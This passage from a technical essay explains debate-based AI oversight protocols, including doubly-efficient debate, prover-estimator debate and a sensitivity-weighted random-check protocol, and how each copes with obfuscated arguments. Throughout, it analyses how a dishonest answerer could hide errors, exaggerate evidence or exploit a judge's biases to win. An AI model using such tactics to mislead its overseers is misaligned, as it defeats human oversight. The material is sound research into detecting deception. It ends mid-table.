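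Barnes also wrote in this discussion that debaters with limited computing power could probably not supervise anything outside NP, because of obfuscated arguments. Demski's restriction therefore takes little away from such debaters, and it lets the opponent read the whole argument and look for the error.

### Writing the whole argument out

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues formally proves that advantage. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. The protocol applies the written-out method from the previous section to a computation of T steps, some of which require human judgment. At each of those steps, the answerer predicts what a person would say. The judge then asks a person at most one question, about the step that the opponent disputes.

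An obfuscated argument fails under this protocol because the opponent can go through the steps one at a time and predict the human verdict on each. To argue that RSA-2048 has no factors by checking every range of possible factors, the answerer would have to write more than 10^300 lines. An honest answerer can write out a test showing that the number isn't prime.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the honest side wins the game of halving a computation even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Honest debaters do work proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. The opponent can run the whole computation itself, so it always knows which half contains the mistake.

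People don't always give the same verdict, so a second version of the protocol has the answerer state the probability that a person would say yes at each step. To draw the outcome, each of the two debaters picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and keep the fractional part, and the step counts as a yes if the result is no larger than the stated probability. Neither side can control the outcome, so a dishonest answerer can't arrange to be slightly lucky at every step.

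Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The answerer leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a number of people whether they see such a flaw. The answerer wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4.

The number of people the judge must ask grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can move when the probabilities of the individual judgments shift slightly. If the answer simply repeats one judgment, K is 1, and the constants in the proof already require about 20 million responses on the disputed step. The proof is not optimized to keep this number small, but fragile arguments remain a problem whatever the constants. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 judgments to come out yes. If each does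 so 99.99% of the time, the conclusion holds about 90% of the time, but at 99.9% each, it holds only 37% of the time. K is then nearly 600, which raises the requirement to about seven trillion responses.

### What the debaters pay

The protocol saves the judge's time by giving the debaters more work. In the example of the model that submits a large change to a software project, the answerer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. In an ordinary debate, the answerer would have to explain only the function under attack.

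A model's own reasoning may be so much shorter than any argument a person could check that producing the checkable version is impractical. Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that if a model has learned its shortcuts from its training data, an argument that people can judge might be about as long as the whole training set.

Checking a single branch doesn't reduce the opponent's work if neither side can locate the error. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person, so the full argument has a million steps. In a two-stage debate, the answerer writes out its 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one, and the answerer explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But if the answerer has chosen steps that neither side can settle, the opponent doesn't know which to pick and has to work through the explanations of all 1,000, which is a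 million steps again.

The 2023 paper left open whether some protocol could let the honest side win with little computation and without a complete written argument. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments among the known limitations of debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol returns to following a single branch, with an opponent that states probabilities instead of locating the error. Under this protocol, a correct answer is guaranteed to win only if its argument can withstand small errors in its sub-answers.

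## Arguments that survive a few errors

An opponent that can't tell which sub-answer is false has to draw one at random. Its chance of drawing a false one depends on how many sub-answers must be false when the conclusion is false. The factoring and coin arguments needed only one false sub-answer at each split, so a random draw almost never found it. Many arguments from evidence need far more, and in October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol that relies on this.

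Their example is a social science agent that defends a statistical assumption by citing published papers. Suppose the assumption stands if most of 99 papers are both correct and in favour of it, and the answerer lists 66 such papers. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 reports are false. An opponent that draws one of the 66 at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false report without knowing which ones are false. It can ignore the other 33 papers, because leaving out a supporting paper would only weaken the answerer's case.

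If the answerer lists only 50 papers, a single false report may determine the conclusion, and checking one paper at random finds that report one time in 50.

| Papers listed as supporting | Fewest false reports if the claim is false | Chance that one draw finds one | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 149 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 26 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 11 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 7 |
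| 99 | 50 | 51% | 5 |

In the first row, the judge would do better to read all 50 papers, but in the other rows it can make a few draws and skip most of the reading.

### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues extend this calculation to any combining rule with a number called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A group of sub-answers is sensitive if reversing all of them, and no others, reverses the conclusion. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive group. To find ρ, one gives each sensitive group B a weight w_B and makes the total as large as possible, while the groups that contain any one sub-answer may not weigh more than 1 together:

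ρ = max Σ_B w_B, where w_B ≥ 0 and Σ_{B∋i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-answer i

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and in a case like this both have the same solution value. The dual gives weights t_i to the sub-answers and makes their total as small as possible, while every sensitive group must weigh at least 1:

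ρ = min Σ_i t_i, where t_i ≥ 0 and Σ_{i∈B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive group B

Dividing the weights by ρ turns them into probabilities, and the two programs then describe a game of hide-and-seek between a liar and a checker. The liar can use the first set of probabilities to choose a sensitive group at random so that each sub-answer is false with probability at most 1/ρ. The checker can use the second set to draw a sub-answer that falls in any given sensitive group with probability at least 1/ρ. Neither can do better against an opponent who plays optimally.

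Suppose all q sub-answers must be true and the answerer says they are. Each sub-answer is then a sensitive group by itself, so its weight in the dual must be at least 1, and the total is at least q. Giving every single-answer group a weight of 1 in the first program also yields q, so ρ = q. Drawing uniformly is optimal for the checker, and it finds a single error with probability 1/q.

Every sensitive group contains at least 17 of the 66 papers, so giving each paper a weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual, and the weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading weight evenly over all groups of 17 gives the same total in the first program, because each paper belongs to 17/66 of those groups. So ρ = 66/17, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

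The stated answers matter as well as the rule. If the rule requires every sub-answer to be true and the answerer says no because exactly one is false, the conclusion depends entirely on that sub-answer, so ρ = 1 and the checker goes directly to it.

The best probabilities for choosing which sub-question to check can also be unequal. Suppose part of the bus report depends on the traffic counters having worked and on traffic having held steady in most of the three similar towns. The answerer says yes to all four sub-questions. One false answer about the counters is enough to overturn the conclusion, but it takes two false answers about the towns. The dual gives the counters a weight of 1 and each town 1/2, so ρ = 2.5. The checker therefore asks about the counters 40% of the time and about each town 20% of the time. If it chose uniformly, it would find a false answer about the counters only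 25% of the time.

Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when any small enough share of the judgments changes. Li and colleagues show that this definition is the special case in which every judgment gets the same weight.

The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes one of the two programs as packing sensitive groups without overloading any bit, and the other as hitting every group with as little weight as possible. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) discusses the measure together with one Aaronson introduced, the average number of bits a randomised verifier has to read to check a claim about an input.

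Fractional block sensitivity also limits how much errors in the sub-answers can affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) call a step ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. They show that a step is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. If each report about a paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion drawn from 66 papers has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, while the limit for the conclusion drawn from 50 papers is 50%. Arguments that are easy to check with a random draw are therefore also rarely overturned by scattered mistakes.

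### The protocol

Before the check, everyone agrees on the combining rule, a depth d and a limit on ρ. The answerer states its answer to the root question, and the two sides then repeat three steps at each level:

1. The answerer splits the current question into q sub-questions and answers all of them. If these answers do not combine into the answer it is defending, it loses.
2. The opponent computes the sensitivity of this step. If it exceeds the limit, the answerer loses.
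3. Otherwise, the opponent draws one sub-question, using the dual weights as probabilities, and the answerer has to defend its answer to that one.

After d levels the question is a leaf, and the judge's verdict decides who wins.

The opponent can prove that a step is too sensitive without knowing whether any sub-answer is false. If the answerer lists 50 of 99 papers, the opponent points out that changing the answer for any one of the 50 would overturn the majority. This gives 50 sensitive groups that don't overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, and ρ is at least 50.

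The opponent's job is therefore much easier than in the earlier forms of debate. It has to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-answers, but it doesn't have to solve any of the sub-questions. If the combining rule is a formula, an ordinary program could do this. The rule has to be simple, though, because the dual has a condition for every sensitive group, and the 66 papers alone contain more than 10^15 groups of 17. A majority vote treats all papers alike, which makes the answer easy to see, but an arbitrary rule over 99 sub-answers might have no such shortcut.

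An honest answerer wins every run if it can find splits within the limit and answer every sub-question correctly. This holds however the opponent picks which sub-question to check, so an opponent that recognises a false sub-answer can check that one directly without putting honest answerers at risk.

### Why a wrong answer is exposed at least once in ρ^d runs

Suppose the answerer is defending a wrong answer at some level, and its split passes both tests. Then, as before, at least one of its sub-answers must be false. Let B be the set of false sub-answers.

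B is a sensitive group because reversing the sub-answers in B makes every sub-answer correct, and the rule then gives the correct answer instead of the one the answerer is defending. In the dual, every sensitive group has total weight at least 1. The split passed the test, so the weights of all the sub-answers add up to at most ρ. The opponent's draw therefore falls in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

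The answerer then has to defend a false sub-answer, and the same reasoning applies one level down. It can choose its next split in any way it likes, knowing everything that has happened so far, and the chance at that level is still at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the probability that it reaches a leaf with a wrong answer, or fails a test before then, is at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^-d

The proof doesn't depend on anyone knowing which sub-answers are false, so it also applies to obfuscated arguments. However, the protocol doesn't make all of them easy to expose. Each split in the coin argument has two sub-claims that must both be true, so its sensitivity is 2 and it passes any per-step limit of 2 or more. With 20 levels, the guaranteed chance of exposing it is 2^-20, again about one in a million. The overseer therefore has to limit ρ^d as a whole, not just the sensitivity of each step.

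For example, if ρ is at most 4 and the depth d is 3, ρ^d is at most 64. At that depth, an answerer cannot use an argument that needs 20 levels to reach anything the judge can settle.

### What the judge saves

A tree of width 99 and depth 3 has 970,299 leaves. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every step, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a wrong root answer. Each run takes one human judgment, so 191 judgments give at least a 95% chance of exposing the error.

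The judge can leave most of the tree unchecked because a false root requires many false leaves. If every conclusion in the tree rests on 66 of 99 sub-answers, a false root requires at least 17 false sub-answers, each of which requires at least 17 false ones below it, and so on. Over three levels, that makes at least 17 × 17 × 17 = 4,913 false leaves among the 287,496 that the opponent's draws can reach, or about 1 in 59.

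The table gives the number of runs for a 95% chance of exposing a wrong answer when each question has 99 sub-questions.

| Sensitivity of every step | Runs at depth 3 (970,299 leaves) | Runs at depth 6 (about 941 billion leaves) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 191 |
| 4 | 191 | about 12,300 |
| 10 | 2,995 | about 3 million |
| 50 | about 374,000 | about 47 billion |
| 99 (all must be true) | about 2.9 million | about 2.8 trillion |

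At a sensitivity of 4, the work needed to check an argument grows roughly as the 0.3 power of the number of leaves. It still grows exponentially with depth, so even a fairly robust argument takes a lot of work to check when it has many levels.

Checking a single branch saves the answerer less work than it saves the judge. The answerer states 297 sub-answers in each run, or nearly 57,000 over 191 runs, while the whole tree has about 980,000. If it has to derive the answers near the root from scratch, those few may take as much work as all the answers below them.

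In training, a detection chance of 1 in 64 means the penalty for an exposed answer has to be more than 63 times the gain from an unexposed one. For a lone wrong leaf in the same tree, the penalty would have to be more than 970,298 times the gain.

As with the Westford table, a harmless mistake can lead the overseer to reject a correct answer. If the answerer has honestly misread one of the 66 papers, an overseer that makes 11 draws and stops at the first failure will reject the correct answer about 15% of the time. Allowing a few failures over more draws works better. If the overseer makes 30 draws and rejects the answer only at the fourth failure, it accepts a false claim with 17 false reports about 3% of the time, and rejects the true claim with one misread paper only about once in a thousand attempts.

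### Why no other checker can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of judgments needed can't fall far below ρ^d. Their result covers trees in which every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ and every leaf asks a different question. The checker can see the whole tree, question the answerer as much as it likes, and have m leaves judged. Even so, the truth of some leaves can be changed so that the root answer changes too, while the checker's probability of accepting moves by at most m/ρ^d. To be right 95% of the time both before and after the change, the checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgments, which is 58 when ρ is 4 and d is 3.

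An earlier section covered the case in which every leaf must be true and showed that some leaf is always unlikely to be opened. The general proof instead relies on a group of leaves that is unlikely to include the opened one.

Suppose a checker opens one of the 66 papers, chosen by any method. A random group of 17 papers includes the opened one with probability 17/66, so for at least one group of 17, the chance that the checker opens a member is at most 17/66. If those 17 reports are false, the conclusion is false, but the checker sees nothing unusual unless it opens one of them.

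The same choice works at each level of a tree. The root has a sensitive group of sub-questions that receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Each sub-question in that group has its own sensitive group, which receives at most 1/ρ of the attention its parent gets, and so on down to the leaves. The leaves chosen this way together receive at most ρ^-d of the checker's judgments, but reversing them reverses the root. With m judgments, the checker opens one of these leaves with probability at most m/ρ^d.

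The leaves have to be different because otherwise the same question could appear at a million leaves, and one judgment would determine the whole result.

The bound counts the judge's and the opponent's lookups together. The written-out protocol from the previous section doesn't violate the bound, because the opponent there looks up every step.

A more important assumption concerns human judgment. Theoretical work on debate usually treats it as an oracle, which answers any question but whose workings can't be inspected. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* counts each query to the oracle as a single step, and models that predict human verdicts query the same oracle. Under this assumption, the only way to learn about a leaf is to ask about that leaf, so the theorem doesn't cover an opponent that recognises a false leaf from its general knowledge.

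*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a similar limit for computations that consult a random function. A checker can't confirm a computation of t steps with far fewer than t consultations of its own, even if it can question a prover with limited computing power. Methods that use the code inside the box can do better, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that the strongest of them could work for human judgment, because someone would have to be able to read the code behind that judgment. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about the box, or an opponent that exploits the answerer's own limits, could give a better protocol.

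### When one error is enough

A long proof in which every step must be right is the worst case. If it has 1,000 steps, the answerer can present them as one split with a sensitivity of 1,000, or halve the proof ten times with a sensitivity of 2 each time. Either way, ρ^d is about 1,000, and the judge would do better to read the proof once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and use debate for the claims that need human judgment.

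This division leaves out some important claims. A contract that one misplaced comma can ruin is as delicate as a proof, but no program can decide whether a passage says what the client meant. Chen and colleagues use contracts as their opening example, yet they consider it natural to assume robustness where people are the judges. People make mistakes, so a result that changes when a few of their verdicts change isn't very meaningful. This is a good reason to distrust a delicate argument, but small errors in a contract still matter.

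They also suggest using redundancy to make arguments robust, by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless judges but does little to reduce the number of checks. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 facts all being true, and five people judge each one. Three wrong verdicts on the same fact still overturn the conclusion. A random check of the 5,000 verdicts has a 3 in 5,000 chance of finding one of them, which is lower than the 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single false fact among the original 1,000.

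Sensitivities multiply down a branch, and any step the conclusion really depends on has a sensitivity of at least 1. So a robust step can never make up for a delicate one elsewhere on the same branch.

Safety arguments often contain single points of failure. In the summary of their safety case, Buhl and colleagues say that debate, a guarantee that the model explores its options properly, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input together give the right training signal. Continued training during use must then keep the model's behaviour in line. The top step therefore has two premises, and the one about the training signal rests on four more. If one of those four is false, a randomly drawn branch has at least a 1 in 8 chance of reaching it. Checking such a branch takes little work, and a limit of four premises per step would allow this argument.

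But each of these premises is a large claim with its own evidence. If the argument for "good human input" in turn depends on ten things that must all be true, the chance falls to 1 in 80. Checking a single branch is practical when there are a few dozen separate points where one failure would bring the argument down, but not when there are a hundred thousand.

Backup systems look better by this measure. Suppose a plant is safe if at least one of three barriers holds, and the answerer says that all three do. If the plant is unsafe, all three statements are false, so any one drawn will be false and the step's sensitivity is 1. Adding barriers makes the plant safer, and the judge needs no extra runs to check the safety argument.

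### True claims that the protocol rejects

If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, the claim is true, but the honest answerer loses at the sensitivity test. If only 49 support it, an honest answerer who says no also loses, because that answer depends on each of the other 50. Li and colleagues find this restriction natural, since a conclusion that depends on every one of 50 uncertain human judgments deserves suspicion.

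Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that their own protocol, which covers the same class of problems by a different method, must reject some true arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones when both depend on fragile splits. They therefore need robustness only to make the protocol useful, and a dishonest answerer gains nothing when an argument lacks robustness.

Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only when the answerer has a robust argument available. Suppose that 50 papers support the claim but the answerer lists 66. Its conclusion is correct and it passes the sensitivity test, but 16 of its reports are false. If the judge settles each paper directly, the answerer survives a single draw 76% of the time, while an honest answerer who lists 50 papers always loses. Training on single runs would therefore reward exaggeration in close cases. If the answerer had to pass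 11 draws, exaggeration would succeed less than 5% of the time, and a small reward for declining to answer would make declining the better choice.

The answerer may also find another argument for the same claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one robust split is enough, even if all the others are fragile. In their example of a large software change, an argument that every line is correct would be fragile. A wide range of tests can support the change more robustly, because the conclusion can hold even if the opponent doubts one of them.

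This flexibility makes the choice of combining rule more important. An answerer has a reason to prefer rules that count many pieces of evidence, even if counting is the wrong way to settle the question. For example, it might claim that free buses cut traffic and propose to settle this by whether most of 99 residents noticed less traffic. Few false reports would then escape the opponent's draws, but the residents could all be right about the traffic and wrong about its cause. The judge has to reject that rule before the first draw, because no number of runs will reveal its flaw afterwards.

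## Letting the answerer choose the branch

In prover-estimator debate, the answerer chooses the branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Li and colleagues designed their protocol to improve on it.

It is safe to let the answerer choose the branch, even if it has something to hide. The opponent only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the answerer gains from its choice only if it finds a mistake in those estimates.

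Estimating how likely an error is is easier than finding it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure that the code contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the programmer probably can't point to one either.

### One debate with numbers

Before the first round, the opponent gives the answerer's main answer a probability, and the answerer receives a small payment with that probability. Each round then has four steps:

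1. The answerer says whether the opponent's figure for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. The opponent gives each sub-claim a probability, which may depend on how the other sub-claims turn out.
3. The combining rule turns these figures into a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from the opponent's earlier figure in the direction the answerer predicted, the answerer gains in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the answerer loses in the same proportion.
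4. The answerer picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

At a leaf, the judge's verdict takes the place of the combining rule. Whatever one side gains, the other loses.

Suppose the answerer of the bus report says that traffic held steady in most of the three similar towns. The answer for each town is the majority result from its three counting sites, and the judge can read the table for one site. Traffic held steady at every site, but the opponent gives the main claim only a 40% chance of being true. The first payment is 8 points, and the stakes are 12 points for the main claim, 18 for a town and 27 for a site.

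The answerer gets 3.2 points on average from the first payment. It then says that the opponent's 40% is too low. If the opponent now admits that all three town claims are true, the combining rule makes the main claim certain. That is a rise of 60 percentage points, so the answerer gains 60% of 12 points, or 7.2.

To avoid this, the opponent needs figures for the towns that agree with 40%. Its best option is to say there is a 40% chance that traffic held steady in all three towns and a 60% chance that it held steady in exactly one, though it doesn't know which. Each town then gets 60%, and neither side gains in this round. But every town's figure is now 40 points too low, so the answerer picks Eastbury and objects to its figure. The opponent can use the same method on Eastbury's three sites, which gives each of them about 73%, and then the judge opens a table.

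| When the truth comes out | Size of the opponent's error | Stake | Answerer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent admits it about the towns | 60 points | 12 | 7.2 |
| The opponent admits it about the sites | 40 points | 18 | 7.2 |
| The judge reads the table | 26.7 points | 27 | 7.2 |

The opponent can spread its error more thinly at each level by a factor of at most 1.5, which is the sensitivity ρ of a majority of three when all three answers are yes. The stakes grow by the same factor, so the opponent gains nothing by waiting. In total it loses 10.4 points on average, compared with 8 if it had accepted the true claim at the start. If every stake were 12 points, it would lose only 3.2 points on top of the first 3.2 by carrying the error down to the judge, so it would lose less by doubting a true claim than by accepting it.

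### An error nobody can find

Suppose the answerer defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Both sides know that one of the sub-claims is false, but neither can tell which.

The opponent gives the main claim 0% and each sub-claim 90%, and adds that exactly one of the ten is false. These figures are consistent, so the answerer gains nothing from the first payment or the first round. It then has to pick a sub-claim and a direction. If it says that 90% is too low, it gains 10% of the stake nine times out of ten and loses 90% the other time, for an average of zero. The average is also zero if it says that 90% is too high. If the answerer splits the chosen sub-claim in the same way, the opponent gives each part 99%, and the average is still zero.

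The answerer still wins the argument about most leaves, as it did with the coins in sealed boxes, but this no longer helps it. The same defence works for RSA-2048. The opponent runs the primality test, gives the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors a probability of 0%, and gives each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factors.

A reader of the 2025 post asked what happens when the answerer knows where the flaw is and the opponent doesn't. An answerer that made the 617-digit number by multiplying two primes it chose would know which range contains a factor. It could say that 50% is too high for that range, be right every time, and earn points by exposing its own false sub-claim. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both sides know the same things, which is plausible if they are copies of one model and the opponent can see the answerer's reasoning or context. A much stronger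 answerer could win with arguments the opponent can't counter.

### What the correction changed

An honest answerer can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the opponent's figures for the sub-claims can't change the conclusion much. The original paper defined a small error using conditional probabilities, the probability of each sub-claim given how the earlier ones turned out. The corrected paper uses marginal probabilities, the probability of each sub-claim taken alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the old definition caused an error in their main theorem, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed.

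The two definitions treat correlated errors differently. Suppose all three town claims are true and the opponent's probabilities may be off by at most 10 percentage points. If this limit covers conditional probabilities, the opponent must give the Eastbury claim at least 90% even when the Northam claim is false, and two or more of the town claims are then false at most 2.8% of the time. If the limit covers only each town claim taken alone, the opponent can say that 15% of the time two of the three claims, chosen at random, are false together. Each town claim still gets 90%, but the main claim falls to 85%.

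An honest answerer can challenge only one sub-claim at a time, and here each one is off by just 10 points. The old definition left out the second kind of error, so it counted some arguments as more stable than they are.

The old theorem also required the error in the conclusion to be smaller than the largest error in any sub-claim. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes pointed out that this ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including any proof that needs every step to be right. If errors can be correlated, no step that the conclusion depends on can meet this requirement. The corrected version allows the error to grow by a factor of ρ at each step, but requires the stakes to start lower.

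The post suggested making arguments stable by taking a majority over many independent pieces of evidence, but left open whether a judge shown three pieces can tell that they are independent. The new definition does not assume independence, but extra evidence also helps less under it. A majority of 99 unanimous reports has a sensitivity of 1.98, compared with 1.5 for three.

The safety case of Buhl and colleagues, which depends on this protocol and names stability as one of its assumptions, appeared before the correction.

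### The two guarantees

A correct answer earns at least the full first reward on average, whatever the opponent does and however much computing power it has. In the example this is 8 points. In general it is ρ^-(d+1) of the stake at the leaf, or 1/256 for a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels. This requires the answerer to have a stable way to split the question and to be able to answer every sub-question that comes up. Irving explained that without the second condition, one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that has plenty of redundant evidence, none of which the answerer could work out.

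The guarantee about wrong answers holds without either condition. For any strategy the answerer uses, some opponent limits the answerer's average reward to at most the first payment times the fraction of questions it answers correctly, plus a small amount.

Without stability, though, the protocol may fail to reward the truth. Suppose a claim needs 50 supporting papers out of 99 and the answerer correctly lists 50. The opponent can give the claim 0% and each listed paper 98%, saying that one of the 50 reports is false. The answerer shows that one of the papers should have been given 100% and gains 2% of the stake. If the answerer had listed 66 papers, the opponent would have had to say that 17 reports were false and give each paper 74%, and the answerer would have gained 26%.

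The opponent in the second guarantee needs a lot of computation because it has to keep a probability for every combination of answers to the q sub-claims. There are 2^q combinations, which is 1,024 for ten sub-claims and more than 10^29 for 99 papers. The proven limit on its computation grows at least with the square of the number of combinations, so the protocol suits claims split into a few parts.

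Reducing the leftover also takes a lot of computation. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, a correct answer earns only 1/256 of the leaf stake. To ensure that the answerer doesn't benefit from answering more than 1% of questions wrong, the opponent must keep the leftover below 1/25,600. The computation grows with the inverse square of the leftover, which contributes a factor of about 655 million. A trained model might need far less, since this is only an upper limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat such factors as constants when they call the opponent's effort comparable to the answerer's.

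The proof doesn't provide a way to build this opponent either. It starts with equal probabilities for all combinations and shifts them whenever the answerer could still earn more than a small amount on average. Each shift removes that gain, and a limited number of shifts is enough. But each shift requires the true answers, so nobody can carry out the procedure for the questions that matter. The proof shows that a good opponent of limited size exists, but training has to find it.

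If training does find it, developers can judge the result from the answerer's average reward. An average close to the honest level means that most of the answers are right, but it is little evidence of that when the opponent is weak.

### Average-case and worst-case soundness

The guarantee about wrong answers covers the training questions only as a whole (average-case), not each question separately (worst-case).

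In the bus example, suppose the opponent leaves the answerer an undeserved 0.08 points per question on average. An answerer that is wrong on 1% of questions could then earn as much as an honest one. Its errors could all be on questions about bus fares, which the opponent might misjudge every time. Repeating the check on the same report wouldn't help, because the opponent would give the same bad estimates.

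The protocol of Li and colleagues has a worst-case guarantee. With two levels and a sensitivity of 1.5, six runs expose a wrong answer to any question at least 97% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Three months after the correction, Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen published the worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems.

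### When honesty is the best strategy

The protocols also differ in what each player has to expect from the other. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first to the strategy that does best against the other player's best reply, and the other player then makes that reply.

In prover-estimator debate, the answerer is the leader. An honest answerer gets the first reward against any opponent, but lying is unprofitable only against an opponent that has adapted to the answerer's way of lying. Suppose the answerer always puts its one false sub-claim third in a list of ten. The opponent's best reply is to assign the third a probability of 0% and the others 100%. If the answerer then moves the false sub-claim to seventh place and says that 100% is too high, it wins the whole stake, and the opponent has to adapt again.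 By contrast, an opponent that picks one of the ten at random finds the false one a tenth of the time, wherever it is.

Honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides in Li and colleagues' protocol. They say that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice, but they report no experiments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on prover-estimator debate and found that it failed to elicit truthful reasoning.

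| | Prover-estimator debate | Protocol of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the branch | The answerer, after seeing the opponent's figures | The opponent, by a weighted random draw |
| What the opponent must judge | How likely each sub-claim is | How the conclusion depends on the sub-answers |
| Opponent's computation | Exponential in q | One linear program per level, easy for simple rules |
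| Wrong answers | Earn too little on average over questions | Lose at least once in ρ^d runs on every question |
| Answerer secretly knows where its error is | Can profit from it | Still loses at the guaranteed rate |
| Correct answer, fragile argument | May earn almost nothing | Loses at once |
| When honesty is best | If the opponent adapts to the answerer | Whatever the other side does |

The older protocol handles fragile arguments slightly better, because an answerer that correctly lists 50 of 99 papers still gets the full reward if the opponent believes it.

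### The cases that remain

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 post but did not think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes later said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, where Barnes and Christiano described the problem. They wanted to know how to distinguish certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones. To avoid being fooled, an overseer could always have ignored every argument that might be obfuscated.

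Barnes wants a protocol that accepts the proof behind the primality test, where a debater would notice a wrong step, and rejects the factoring argument, where nobody would notice one. Prover-estimator debate is not guaranteed to reward either argument, because an opponent can assign a little doubt to each step.

Barnes also called the paper's title, which refers to avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading" and expected it to change. The corrected version has the same title.

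Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment and said the team hoped to run more experiments with people and build question sets that elicit obfuscated arguments, since later studies had been too small to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case, saw more progress. In his view, readers who had thought that obfuscation let wrong answers win should change their minds on learning that it only keeps some correct answers from winning. This helps an overseer who mainly fears being deceived, but does little for one who needs an answer to a question that has only fragile arguments.

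Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as always finding cheerful claims probable. An answerer could support a false claim entirely with cheerful sub-claims. If the opponent predicts the judge's verdicts, its probabilities for the sub-claims contradict its low probability for the main claim. If it keeps its probabilities consistent, it loses at the leaf. Irving replied that such a bias can produce wrong results even if the judge checks every leaf. He was particularly concerned about plans to use these methods on automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

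How much the stability condition excludes depends on how often true claims have stable arguments. Barnes suggested that some honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But Barnes also mentioned that a model translating a language without parallel texts may know the answer and have no such argument. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

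## Checking a single answerer without an opponent

The protocols that cope with obfuscated arguments still need a second model that works against the answerer. Chen and colleagues object that this may assume too much, because the two models need equal abilities, their training has to give them good reason to argue properly, and one of them has to be truthful. An overseer who distrusts a model also has little reason to trust a copy of it as the opponent.

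Without an opponent, the checker has to choose a branch at random, and in a large tree a random branch almost never ends at a lone wrong leaf. But mathematicians have known since 1990 that if the leaves come from a formula, one random path can expose nearly every false answer.

### One random path through a sum

The formula 3xy + 5yz + 2x, where x, y and z can each be 0 or 1, has eight possible combinations of inputs. These are the leaves of a tree of width 2 and depth 3, and the formula's values at these leaves add up to 24. Suppose the answerer claims that the total is 25 and supports this with a list of the eight values, one of them wrong. A checker who tested one value at random would find the error one time in eight.

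The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised, exposes the same lie about 97% of the time. All its arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts, so every number lies between 0 and 100. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, describes the same three steps for each variable:

1. The answerer leaves the current variable open, adds up over the variables still to come, and sends the resulting formula.
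2. The checker puts 0 and then 1 into this formula and confirms that the two results add up to the current claim.
3. The checker draws a random number from 0 to 100 and puts it into the formula. The result becomes the next claim.

After the last variable, the checker puts all the drawn numbers into the original formula and compares the result with the final claim. The table shows one run. The values in brackets are the true ones, which the checker never sees.

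| Variable | Current claim | True formula | Formula the answerer sends | Number drawn | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 25 (24) | 14x + 5 | 15x + 5 | 40 | 100 (60) |
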